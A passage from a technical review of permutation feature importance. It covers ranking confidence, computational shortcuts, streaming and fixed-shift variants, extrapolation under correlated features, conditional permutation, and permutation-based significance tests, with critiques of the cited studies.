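Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, compared the two kinds of noise by simulation. They generated data from two formulas and used each formula itself as the model, so that training would add no variation. For each combination of rows and repeats, they computed the scores of ten features 100 times. The standard deviation of the scores hardly changed with the number of repeats and fell steadily as the number of rows rose. They did not test a trained network, whose errors would be less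 regular, but the argument for more rows does not require an exact model.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Analysts often report only the order of the features, and the order can be unstable even when each score looks reasonably precise. Neuhof and Benjamini give an example with data on bicycle rentals. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 rows and ranked the features of one fixed model on each. The most frequent ranking appeared in 69 percent of the samples and another in 29 percent, and the two differed in where they placed the month and whether the day was a working day. (The model consisted of boosted trees, and the scores were average SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features, but the ranking problem is the same for permutation importance.)

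The method gives each feature a range of ranks. It starts from a table with one row per observation and one column per feature. Each entry is the rise in that observation's loss when that feature is shuffled. The calculation then has three steps.

1. For every pair of features, take the difference between their two columns and run a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error.
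2. Make the tests stricter to allow for their number. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on.
3. For each feature, count how many others are significantly more important and how many are significantly less important. With 7 features, one that has two others significantly above it and two significantly below it must rank between third and fifth.

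With 90 percent confidence, all the ranges simultaneously contain the true ranks, meaning the ranks the features would have for this model with infinitely many rows. Because the confidence level covers all the ranges together, an analyst can pick out the top five features after seeing the results without invalidating the ranges.

In the bicycle example, 50 rows were enough to establish that hour ranked first and year second. Working day ranked fourth, but it was not significantly different from temperature, which ranked third, or month, which ranked fifth, so its rank could be anywhere from third to fifth.

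Correcting for many tests requires many more rows when there are many features. With 200 features there are 39,800 one-sided comparisons, and the strictest of them requires a gap of about 4.6 standard errors instead of 2. This raises the number of rows needed from 4s²/d² to about 21s²/d². That is practical on a large table, because the rows already exist and the only added computation is the forward passes.

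In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the ranges were wider than necessary, and all of them contained the true ranks in nearly 100 percent of trials instead of the intended 90. A simpler method, which resamples the rows and records how much each rank varies, fell short of 90 percent in some settings. But their own method failed when a few rows had extremely large values. In one such simulation, the ranges from Holm's procedure were all correct in 8 percent of trials with 100 rows and in 1 percent with 500 or more. A variant that sets the correction by resampling did better, but its rate also fell, from 63 percent with 100 rows to 14 percent with 3,000. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the t-test with a more robust test in such cases. Squared error can easily produce extreme values, because a shuffled value occasionally makes a network's prediction absurd, so it is worth checking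 how much of a feature's score comes from the worst 1 percent of rows before relying on the ranges.

### Scoring fewer features

Most of the 200 features in a large table may hardly matter, and their scores do not need to be precise. An analyst can first shuffle every feature once on 100,000 rows, which takes 20 seconds in the worked case. Shuffling only the 20 highest-scoring features on the remaining 9.9 million rows then takes about another three and a half minutes. The second stage should use different rows because some features will have reached the top 20 partly by luck, and their scores on the original rows would be too high. Leaving out 100,000 of 10 million rows has almost no effect on precision.

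A large number of features need not make permutation importance slow if the dataset is of moderate size. In *GraphDTI*, Liu, Singha and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict whether a drug acts on a given protein, using 1,412 features: 300 for the drug, 300 for the protein, 512 for the site where the drug binds, and 300 for the network of interacting proteins. They ranked the features by permutation importance, then tested networks that used different numbers of the top features on a separate dataset. Performance was best with 400 features and worse with fewer than 200 or more than 1,200. Shuffling each feature once across all 90,353 drug-protein pairs takes about 128 million forward passes, or two minutes at a million rows per second.

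Shuffling related columns together reduces the number of passes further. If the 200 features form 20 groups, ten repeats take 201 passes instead of 2,001, and the time falls to 34 minutes. The analyst can then score the individual features in the few groups that matter. The four blocks of features in the drug study would need only five passes with one shuffle each. Scoring the blocks would also show why only 3 percent of the 400 selected features described the drug. The network might have made little use of the drug's structure, or the 300 drug features might have carried much of the same information, so that each looked dispensable on its own.

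Screening features by group would miss two features whose effects cancel when they are shuffled together. To catch such a pair, an analyst has to shuffle the features separately at least once, on a small sample.

### Making each pass cheaper

A graphics processor (GPU) evaluates thousands of rows in parallel and is inefficient when it receives only a few at a time. It also has to wait while data move into its memory. At 4 bytes per value, the 10 million rows take up 8 gigabytes, so reading the whole table for each of the 2,001 passes moves about 16 terabytes. The analyst can avoid most of this transfer by reversing the order of the loops. The program then loads one batch of rows, creates all the altered versions of that batch on the GPU, and adds up their losses before loading the next batch, so it reads the table only once.

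The replacement values should still come from the whole table. Shuffling only within a batch makes the scores slightly too low, and if the rows are sorted, it replaces each value with one from a similar row. A single column of 10 million values takes only 40 megabytes, so a program can keep the column being shuffled in memory and pick values from any part of it. The network must also be in evaluation mode, because some networks have layers that rescale each row according to the other rows in the batch during training. If these layers stay in training mode, the altered rows affect one another's predictions.

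Each feature's importance can be computed independently, so several processors can share the work. The scikit-learn function does this by distributing the columns among them. This shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

The first layer offers a real saving in many networks for tables. Shuffling one feature changes only one term in each unit's weighted sum. The program can store the sums from the original pass and update them:

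new sum = old sum + weight × (new value − old value).

The later layers then run as usual. For a network with 200 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and one output, a full forward pass takes 42,112 multiplications, of which 25,600 are in the first layer. With the update, the first layer takes 128 and the whole pass 16,640, a reduction by a factor of about 2.5. For a network shaped like the one in the drug study, with 1,412 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and two outputs, the reduction is nearly twelvefold. Running times may improve less than this, because a GPU often spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them. The update doesn't work if the network's first operation mixes the features nonlinearly, and it saves little in a deep network with few inputs.

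### Data that arrive as a stream

Some datasets never exist as a complete table. An electricity company may receive new readings every minute and keep adjusting its model. Fumagalli and colleagues designed a version of permutation importance for such data, which updates every score as each row arrives. The program takes the feature's value from an earlier row, puts it into the new row, and measures how much the loss rises. It then computes

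new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × rise in loss,

where α is a small number such as 0.001. Each new row costs one forward pass plus one for every feature, and the program needs to store only a limited set of earlier rows.

A given α corresponds to averaging over a window of N rows, with α = 2/(N + 1). For α = 0.001 the window is about 2,000 rows, and the score is as noisy as an ordinary average over 2,000 rows, however many rows have been processed. With s equal to 1, the score cannot reliably separate features whose importances differ by less than 0.045. For a network that no longer changes, an ordinary running average is better because it becomes more precise with every row. The analyst can also stop early once the ranking settles, but should decide on the stopping rule beforehand, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant gap produces too many false positives.

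Fumagalli and colleagues compared their streaming scores with ordinary permutation importance on five datasets, using fixed models. One of the models was a small neural network with layers of 128 and 64 units, trained on about 45,000 bank records. They scaled the scores to between 0 and 1, then summed the absolute differences across features. The median total was about 0.13 for the network and between 0.01 and 0.04 for three of the four tree-based models. The streaming scores were therefore close to the ordinary ones, but not interchangeable for features that were nearly tied.

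How the program chooses earlier rows matters when the data change over time. In one test on a stream of electricity prices, the most important feature swapped values with another feature partway through. Choosing uniformly from all earlier rows gave wrong scores after the swap, because many of the borrowed values no longer resembled current ones. Favoring recent rows gave scores close to those from a full recalculation. The models in these tests were random forests that adapted to new data, not neural networks.

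### One fixed shift instead of random shuffles

Dorador proposes replacing the random shuffles of each feature with a single fixed rearrangement. The preferred version, called the rank shift, sorts a feature's values and moves each one by half the length of the list, so that among 1,000 rows the row with the lowest value receives the 501st lowest. If ranks are arranged in a circle, with the highest next to the lowest, no other rearrangement moves every value at least as far. A faster version, the index shift, skips the sorting and moves each value by half the table's length in the existing row order.

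Both need 1 + p passes. Dorador describes them as at least an order of magnitude faster than ten random shuffles, but the average times in the main tests show a smaller gain. The times below are in milliseconds.

| Model and outcome | Rank shift | Index shift | One random shuffle | Ten random shuffles | Ten shuffles ÷ rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear | 24.9 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 98.4 | 4.0 |
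| Linear regression, nonlinear | 25.3 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 98.2 | 3.9 |
| Logistic regression, linear | 27.1 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 189.1 | 7.0 |
| Logistic regression, nonlinear | 27.0 | 20.9 | 26.0 | 185.1 | 6.9 |

The rank shift was about four to seven times faster than ten shuffles, and the index shift was five to nine times faster. Dorador reports a 105-fold speed-up on a set of mortgage records. Replacing ten shuffles with one shift reduces the number of forward passes at most tenfold, so the rest of the speed-up must come from avoiding overhead in scikit-learn, which took 42 milliseconds for a calculation that the shift finished in less than half a millisecond. With a large network the speed-up would approach tenfold, but a single random shuffle would be just as fast.

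Dorador also reports that the rank shift is more accurate. For linear regression with a linear outcome, the scores' average correlation with the true importances was 0.953 for the rank shift, 0.900 for one random shuffle and 0.910 for ten. Averaging ten shuffles would remove most of the error caused by the randomness of shuffling, so the small difference between one shuffle and ten suggests that this randomness was not the main source of error. More likely, the rank shift did better because its score was the average squared change in the model's predictions, whereas the score for random shuffles was the rise in loss, which also contains the noise in the outcomes. A score based on predictions is less noisy, but it cannot distinguish a feature that improves the predictions from one that makes them worse.

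If the number of rows is even, the index shift is the split-in-half estimator of Fisher and colleagues, so it has the same weakness when the table is sorted. It is also no more precise than a random shuffle. In the earlier example with a normally distributed x, its variance is 24/m, compared with 20/m for one random shuffle and 12.8/m for the average of ten. The index shift gives the same answer every time it runs on the same table, but so does a random shuffle with a recorded seed, and reordering the rows would change the index shift's answer.

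The rank shift doesn't depend on the order of the rows, apart from ties, but its systematic error varies with the feature. If a model is linear in a feature that takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, the rank shift gives twice the score of a random shuffle, because it changes the value in every row rather than in about half of them. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives 1.5 times the score. Two features of equal importance can therefore receive scores in the ratio 4 to 3.

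Nonlinear effects can cause much larger errors. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the network correctly predicts an outcome of cos(4πx). The rank shift replaces x with x + ½ or x − ½, and

cos(4π(x ± ½)) = cos(4πx ± 2π) = cos(4πx).

The rank shift leaves every prediction of cos(4πx) unchanged, so it gives the feature an importance of zero. Random shuffling gives an importance of 1, which is twice the variance of cos(4πx). For cos(2πx), random shuffling also gives 1, but the shift reverses the sign of every prediction and gives 2. A network could easily learn a pattern like cos(4πx) from real data. If traffic has equal peaks at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and the records cover all hours evenly, the rank shift moves each record by twelve hours, and the hour of the day may appear unimportant.

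Dorador's accuracy tests could not have revealed this problem because they used linear and logistic regressions, whose predictions only rise or only fall as a feature increases. This was true even for the tests with nonlinear outcomes. Two case studies use a random forest, but the paper includes no neural networks.

A fixed shift is also less useful on a large dataset. Dorador proves that the shift has a smaller expected squared error than random shuffling only if its extra systematic error is small compared with the noise of shuffling. That noise shrinks as rows are added, while the systematic error of the rank shift stays the same. In the normal example with 10 million rows, one random shuffle estimates an importance of 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, and it needs no more forward passes than the shift.

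## Correlated features and predictions outside the data

When two features are correlated, shuffling one of them can combine values that never occur together. If a dataset includes a child who is 120 cm tall and weighs 25 kg and an adult who is 185 cm tall and weighs 79 kg, a shuffle that swaps their weights makes the network predict for a 79 kg child and a 25 kg adult. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), an extended version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch, gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

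The number of such rows depends on the correlation. Suppose two features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and have correlation ρ. Their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ) in the real rows and 2 after one feature is shuffled. If we call a row unusual when this difference is more than three of its original standard deviations from zero, 0.3 percent of real rows are unusual.

| Correlation | Unusual rows after shuffling |
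|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 76% |

Weak correlations between features do little harm. But when two features have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling one of them makes about a third of the rows unlike almost anything in the training data. These rows tend to have the largest changes in the shuffled feature, so they account for much more than a third of the importance score. They contribute nearly 80 percent of it if the true function is linear, the model matches that function, and the loss is squared error.

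### How extrapolation changes the score

Predicting for inputs unlike the training data is known as extrapolation. Training adjusts a network's predictions only on the training rows, so its predictions elsewhere depend on the shape of the function it happened to learn. Take the two identical temperature sensors again, and suppose the network predicts

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + c(x₁ − x₂)².

The second term is zero on every real row, so the network is exactly right on those rows for any c, and the analyst cannot use held-out rows to tell which value of c the network has. Shuffling x₁ gives the difference between the sensors a variance of 2. If the temperatures are normally distributed, the average fourth power of that difference is 12, so the importance of x₁ is 0.5 + 12c². This is 0.5 if c is 0, 3.5 if c is 0.5, and 12.5 if c is 1.

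This can happen in ordinary model fitting. Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 rows in which x₂ was an almost exact copy of x₁ and neither was related to the outcome. They trained a linear model with interactions on 70 percent of the rows, and it explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the rest. The fitted model contained the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, a smaller version of the cancelling pair x₁ − x₂ described earlier. Shuffling either feature adds about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to a mean squared error of 0.01, so both appeared relevant under permutation importance.

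Some algebra shows why extrapolation tends to raise scores. Suppose the network matches the true function on real rows but differs from it by an amount h on shuffled rows. Let Δ be the true function's value on a real row minus its value on the shuffled row. With squared error,

importance = mean of Δ² − 2 × mean of Δh + mean of h².

The first term is the importance the true function would give. If h is as likely to be positive as negative from one training run to the next, the middle term averages to zero. The last term can't be negative, so random extrapolation errors inflate the score on average. If a network's predictions flatten out beyond the data, h tends to have the same sign as Δ, and the score can be too low.

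### Simulations with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues measured the effect with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Only x₁ and x₂ were correlated, with a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. They trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units on datasets of 2,000 rows. They shuffled each feature on the training rows and averaged its importance rank over 50 simulated datasets. The first five features have equal coefficients and equal variances, so they should tie in importance, below x₉ and x₁₀.

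All three models gave this order when the features were independent. With the correlation at 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉. A tiny bias could put x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, because all five should tie, but it would take a large bias to put them above x₉. Importance grows with the square of the coefficient, so x₉ should score 1.44 times as much as x₁. If the score of x₉ was about right, extrapolation must have added at least 44 percent to the score of x₁ whenever x₁ ranked higher.

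In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which made the correct average rank for both fourth from the bottom. They varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. With few rows, even a modest correlation made both features rank too high. Larger datasets removed this error for weak correlations, but for strong ones the average rank never fell below fifth from the bottom.

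The cause differs between forests and networks. Hooker and colleagues examined it with 200 rows, two features with a correlation of 0.9, and an outcome equal to x₁ plus noise. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows that share a final branch with the new row. In a corner with no data, that branch must extend along either x₁ or x₂ until it includes training rows, so the prediction often changes with x₂ even though x₂ is irrelevant. They also trained 100 networks and found that the standard deviation between the networks' predictions grew sharply away from the data. This variation corresponds to the h² term in the formula above.

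*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment with the same outcome formula and number of rows (2,000), but different software for training the models, and found no such inflation for networks. With a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gave x₁ and x₂ higher scores in the random forest, while their scores in the network and the linear regression stayed close to those for independent features. The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so it had learned the true function almost perfectly. A straight-line relationship is also about the easiest to extend beyond the data. Networks therefore don't always overrate correlated features, but a network that is accurate on real rows may still do so.

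### The case for one more model

The subtitle of the paper by Hooker and colleagues is that variable importance "requires at least one more model". A trained network turns any set of inputs into a prediction, but it gives no indication of which inputs occur together. To avoid impossible rows, the analyst must either model how the feature depends on the others or train a new network that doesn't use the feature's real values. Hooker and colleagues compare four ways to do this:

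- Leave the feature out and retrain, as in LOCO.
- Shuffle the feature's column and retrain, which keeps the number of inputs the same.
- Keep the original network, but replace the feature's values with ones that are plausible given the rest of the row. This is conditional permutation.
- Make the same replacement and also retrain.

On ten simulated datasets of 200 rows, the four measures agreed on the order of the features for forests, networks and linear models, apart from random variation. All of them gave x₁ and x₂ less importance when the two were correlated, because each can partly replace the other. For a linear feature with coefficient b, the score from conditional permutation is

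2b² × variance of x that remains once the other features are known.

In the ten-feature example, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.9 lowers the true value for x₁ from 0.167 to 0.033. This puts x₁ below x₇, whose coefficient is half as large. With squared error and the true function, the LOCO score is exactly half the conditional score, so the two rankings are the same.

Hooker and colleagues also found a difference on real data, using a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it without retraining the model, but quite unimportant when they retrained after shuffling. The dataset also records a "feels-like" temperature, which probably explains the drop.

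Retraining on a shuffled column can still give misleading results. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added useless features, each with a correlation of 0.7 with one of the useful ones. They trained random forests and similar tree ensembles with and without shuffling the useless features, then tested whether shuffling made predictions worse. The test should have given false alarms 5 percent of the time, but in many settings the rate was far higher. When they replaced the useless features with values that preserved the correlations, the rate was close to 5 percent. They therefore recommend combining replacement with retraining, though this requires the most computation.

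The analyst doesn't need another model if the correlated features form a group that is independent of the rest. The whole group can then be shuffled together, and every new row will be plausible. Applied to the true function, this gives x₁ and x₂ a joint importance of about 0.63, well above the 0.375 of x₁₀, the most important single feature. Conditional permutation gives each of the pair only 0.033. Both figures are correct, because the outcome depends heavily on what the two features have in common and very little on how they differ. Reporting only the conditional scores could easily lead a reader to dismiss both features.

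### How conditional permutation generates values

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, developed a version for deep neural networks. The network stays fixed, and the extra model is a random forest that predicts the feature from the other features. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the forest to predict feature j from all the others.
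2. For each held-out row, subtract the forest's prediction from the real value. The result is the residual, the part of the feature that the others don't explain.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to the forest's prediction for that row. This gives the replacement value.
5. Run the network on the altered rows and record the rise in loss.

In the example of the child and the adult, suppose the forest predicts weights of 23 kg and 82 kg from their heights. The residuals are +2 kg and −3 kg. Swapping them gives the child a weight of 20 kg and the adult 84 kg, both of which are believable.

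Chamma and colleagues also describe an alternative that samples a replacement from the rows in the same final branch of the forest's trees. Hooker and colleagues trace the general idea to a 2008 method by Strobl and colleagues, which was specific to random forests.

If the feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the outcome, an accurate replacement value is just as compatible with the outcome as the real one. The altered rows then follow the same distribution as the real rows, and the expected loss doesn't change, however badly the network extrapolates. Ordinary shuffling has no such property. Chamma and colleagues prove that under ordinary shuffling in a linear model, the score of a useless but correlated feature doesn't shrink to zero as held-out rows accumulate. Suppose the outcome is x₂ plus noise, x₁ is useless, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9.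 A model that splits the weight and predicts 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ gives x₁ a score of

2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.29,

no matter how many rows the analyst uses. Conditional permutation gives zero.

The result depends on how well the forest predicts the feature. If the forest predicts the same average for every row, the procedure becomes ordinary shuffling. If it memorizes the rows it is applied to, the residuals are zero, so the replacement values equal the originals and every feature gets an importance of zero. Chamma and colleagues found that tuning the forest, particularly the depth of its trees, was enough to make the error rates reliable in their tests.

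### Error rates, power and running time

Chamma and colleagues turned each score into a test by dividing it by its estimated standard deviation. They used deep networks to compare conditional permutation with ordinary shuffling. In the first experiment, each dataset had 300 rows and 100 features. The features formed ten blocks, and the correlation within each block ranged from 0 to 0.8. The outcome depended on five features, partly through a logarithm and a product. Over 100 runs, conditional permutation wrongly declared useless features important at the intended rate of 5 percent. With ordinary shuffling, the rate rose above 5 percent as the correlation increased.

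Ordinary shuffling and conditional permutation were almost equally good at ranking relevant features above useless ones, and they had similar power (the share of relevant features detected). Ordinary shuffling detected slightly more at high correlations, but there it also made too many false detections. The pattern was similar in a second experiment with 50 features, a correlation of 0.8, 100 to 1,000 rows, and five kinds of outcome. Conditional permutation therefore helped mainly in deciding which features to dismiss, and it changed the order near the top only a little.

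LOCO also controlled false detections. In a comparison on 1,000 rows and 50 features, using the same type of network, LOCO and conditional permutation both ranked the features well, but LOCO took far longer because it requires retraining. In a wider benchmark, LOCO used random forests and had low power. Conditional permutation with a random forest also had low power, so the model probably explains that result better than any weakness of LOCO.

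Conditional permutation took only slightly longer than ordinary shuffling in these tests, but the extra models it trains could add more time on a large table. With the 200 features and 10 million rows of the earlier example, ordinary shuffling takes 5.6 hours and LOCO takes 3.5 days. If each forest trains in one minute on a sample of the rows, 200 forests add 3.3 hours, so conditional permutation would take about nine hours plus the time to predict the replacement values. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the time spent training forests, because there are twice as many forests and each has twice as many inputs.

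Chamma and colleagues also applied ordinary and conditional permutation to data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Their networks predicted age, cognition, mood and habits from brain measurements and social variables. For age, conditional permutation rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation had found important. Nobody knows which of the 16 are irrelevant, but the reduction is consistent with the simulations. Most of the features had low correlations, and the two methods gave similar rankings overall.

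When two features carry almost the same information, conditional permutation scores both at about zero, even if together they are the best predictors in the dataset. Chamma and colleagues attribute this to the definition of conditional importance and suggest removing near-duplicates beforehand or scoring groups of features.

### Keeping the replacement values realistic

Shuffled residuals can still produce impossible values. A residual of −15 kg is ordinary for an adult, but it would give the child in the example a weight of 8 kg. Borgonovo and colleagues reduce this problem by converting each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the extremes lie a few units away. They predict the feature and shuffle the residuals on that scale, then convert the results back to the original units, which keeps every replacement value within the feature's observed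 range.

The new rows provably follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features, once converted, are jointly normal. That condition is reasonable for many continuous measurements, but it fails for pairs such as sex and pregnancy, where both features have only two values and one combination is impossible.

Borgonovo and colleagues tested the method on the Boston Housing data, where the task is to predict the median house price in 506 districts from 13 features. The effect of restricting the shuffles differed greatly across three models.

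| Model | R² on test data | Effect of restricting the shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with products of feature pairs | 0.92 | Land zoned for large lots fell from about 220 to 0.72, and crime rate from about 95 to 0.65 |
| Neural network with two layers of seven units | 0.85 | Highway access fell to about a quarter of its original score, but the leading features stayed the same |
| Random forest | 0.80 | Scores changed much less than in the other models |

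The linear regression's score of 220 is absurdly high. The outcome has a variance of 84, so even using a random district's price as the prediction for each district would give a squared error of only about 169. This regression multiplies features together, and multiplying two values that never occur together can produce enormous predictions. The plain regression in the ten-feature simulation has no such products, so it was unaffected. A random forest predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so its predictions can't fall outside the range of those outcomes.

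For the neural network, Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that extrapolation had little effect overall, but they also describe the scores of highway access and property tax as inflated. These statements are easier to reconcile if part of the fall in those scores came from the change of definition. Highway access and property tax have a correlation of about 0.9 in these data. In the ten-feature example, a correlation that strong cut the importance of x₁ to a fifth even for the true function, which doesn't extrapolate at all. A fall to a quarter is therefore not evidence that the network's predictions went wrong. The result also comes from one small network on one small dataset, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

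### Whether importance should respect correlation

Dorador calls it "not a bug, but a feature" that ordinary shuffling ignores correlations between features. Dorador's aim is to assess one fixed model, and using other features in place of the shuffled one would require a different model.

This argument is strong when the goal is to audit a model. Suppose a lender's network uses applicants' sex, and the other features predict sex almost perfectly. Conditional permutation would replace nearly every value with an identical one and give sex a score close to zero, even if the network used nothing else. Ordinary shuffling would reveal that the network relies on sex. Hooker and colleagues don't dispute this. They explicitly set aside the "model audit" and ask how well a score estimates the relationship in the real world.

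Dorador is right that model importance needs no correction for correlation, but the score measures how much the error would rise if one column became wrong independently of the others, as can happen when a sensor fails or an applicant misstates one answer. If the features always move together in use, much of the score may reflect behavior that will never occur. Borgonovo and colleagues check for this by plotting the network's predictions with and without shuffling, which needs no extra forward passes. A long tail of implausible predictions is a warning sign. Dorador's tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because no correlation in them exceeded 0.3.

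For population importance, the answer depends on which of the two definitions the analyst uses. If it means the loss of accuracy when the best possible predictor lacks the feature, Hooker and colleagues are right, and the analyst should use LOCO or conditional permutation. Ewald and colleagues show that a nonzero true conditional score always means that the feature carries information beyond the others, whereas a nonzero ordinary score does not always mean this. If population importance instead means the effect of shuffling the feature in the true function, the quantity being estimated ignores correlation, as Dorador would want. But a trained network is then an unreliable substitute for the true function, because the two may differ on the shuffled rows. Conditional permutation doesn't solve this, since it estimates a different quantity.

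Learner importance is an average of model importances, so ordinary shuffling is correct for it by definition. But the objection of Hooker and colleagues applies again if a scientist uses it to estimate population importance. Averaging the scores of 50 networks makes the result more precise, but the h² term is positive in every network and doesn't average out, so a correlated pair can remain overrated however many networks the scientist trains.

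## Testing whether a feature's importance is greater than zero

On held-out rows, a feature unrelated to the outcome scores about zero, but almost never exactly zero, so a score of 0.003 may reflect a weak real effect or luck. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "this feature is unrelated to the outcome", and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Analysts usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

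A permutation test is one way to get a p-value. To test whether crop yields rise with rainfall, an analyst computes the correlation between the two columns, then shuffles the yields 999 times and recomputes the correlation each time. If 12 of the shuffled correlations are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The analyst adds 1 to both numbers because the real order is also one of the possible orders. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that published p-values in genomics are often too low by about 1/m, where m is the number of shuffles.

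Permutation importance also shuffles a column, but its score alone is not a test because it doesn't include the range of scores a useless feature would get.

### What the plus-or-minus figure covers

In its diabetes example, scikit-learn reports an importance of 0.204 ± 0.050 for the blood measurement s5. The ± 0.050 covers only the variation between shuffles, so the range is not a confidence interval for the importance of s5. The example's code lists only features whose average score is more than two standard deviations above zero. This is a rough permutation test of the narrow null hypothesis that a feature is unrelated to the outcome and to every other feature. If that were true of s5, its real order would be just another random order, and the model's accuracy on the real table would look like one more draw from its accuracies on shuffled tables. The real accuracy is about four standard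 deviations above the shuffled average. Rejecting the null hypothesis could still mean only that s5 is correlated with other features.

The standard error of the 30-shuffle average is the wrong basis for the test because it shrinks toward zero as the analyst adds shuffles. With enough shuffles, almost any feature the model uses would pass or fail decisively, even though the data would still come from the same few patients. *Cancer Stem Cell Markers*, a study of ovarian cancer data, reports a test with a similar problem. The researchers shuffled each feature 30 times on each of 170 models, then ran a Wilcoxon test on the 5,100 scores with a threshold of p < 0.01. With that many scores, an average excess of only about 3 percent of a standard deviation is enough to reach the threshold. The Wilcoxon test assumes independent measurements, but these scores all came from one dataset and each model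 contributed 30 of them, so the evidence was much weaker than the p-values implied.

### Shuffling the outcome and retraining

Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, proposed a test known as PIMP. They wanted to correct a bias in random forests, which favor categorical features with many categories, but the procedure works for any model:

1. Train a model on the real data and compute the permutation importance of every feature.
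2. Shuffle the outcome column, train a new model and compute the importances again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. This gives each feature a set of null scores.
4. Compare each feature's real score with its null scores.

The p-value can be the share of null scores at least as high as the real score, with the correction described above. Altmann and colleagues instead fit a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to the null scores and calculate the p-value from that distribution, so that they need fewer retrainings.

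PIMP requires one training run for each shuffle of the outcome, plus the original run with the unshuffled outcome, regardless of the number of features. In the earlier example with 10 million rows and 200 features, 100 shuffles take about 47 hours, including scoring on a sample of 100,000 rows.

Shuffling the outcome preserves the correlations between features but breaks the outcome's link to all of them at once. It therefore simulates the case where no feature is related to the outcome, which *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* calls the "complete null hypothesis". A significant score for one feature rejects this hypothesis but doesn't prove that the feature itself matters. In the earlier model 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂, the useless feature x₁ scored 0.29 because it was correlated with x₂. Models trained on shuffled outcomes would give it scores near zero,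 so x₁ would be significant under PIMP.

PIMP can also miss weak effects, because shuffling the outcome turns all of its variance into noise, including the part the features could explain. In a linear regression whose features explain 90 percent of the outcome's variance, the standard deviation of coefficients fitted to shuffled outcomes is about √10, or 3.2, times that of the real coefficients across samples. A small real effect is then hard to distinguish from the null results.

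Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *A Target Permutation Test for Statistical Significance of Feature Importance*, apply the same idea to neural networks, but they score features by average absolute gradient instead of permutation importance. This score measures how steeply the network's prediction changes with the feature. They compute it for the real network, then repeatedly shuffle the outcome, retrain with identical settings and count how often the retrained network's score is larger than the real one's. Their formula doesn't add one to both this count and the number of shuffles, so it can return a p-value of zero.

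In simulations with five features, three of which mattered, each test used 100 retrainings. The test identified the right three for linear and nonlinear outcomes, and it did not flag a useless feature even when that feature's correlation with the others was 0.9. However, it missed weak effects. When one feature had a coefficient of 1, the test found the two weaker features if their coefficients were at least 0.14 but missed them below 0.12. The linear calculation predicts this kind of loss.

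The useless features had p-values close to 1. Poor calibration is a more likely explanation than the one Biswas and colleagues tentatively suggest, that networks are better at identifying significance. If a test is exact, the p-values of useless features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values consistently near 1 mean that networks trained on noise have steeper gradients than the real network has for a useless feature. The test then produces few false positives but has less power.

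Biswas and colleagues also ran the test on 12 real datasets, retraining a small network 200 times on each, and then trained several kinds of model on the significant features alone. With a dataset on home-equity loans, 12 of the 23 features were enough for every model to match or exceed its performance with all of them. On two of the six regression datasets, R² fell by about 0.02. These results support the test as a way to shorten a list of inputs. They are weak evidence that the p-values are right, since a relevant feature can also be dispensable if another carries the same information. (Equifax, a credit-reporting company, funded the work.)

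### Testing the rise in loss row by row

PermFIT, which Mi, Zou and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models*, doesn't retrain on shuffled outcomes. Its null hypothesis is that shuffling the feature would not change the predictions of the true function. The steps are as follows:

1. Divide the data into folds and train a model on the rows outside each fold.
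2. Shuffle the feature within the held-out fold and record the rise in loss for every row.
3. Average the rises over all n rows, and divide their standard deviation by √n to get a standard error.
4. Divide the average by the standard error and read a one-sided p-value from the normal distribution.

(The variance formula printed in the paper leaves out the division by n, although the text includes it. A program that followed the printed formula would find almost nothing significant.)

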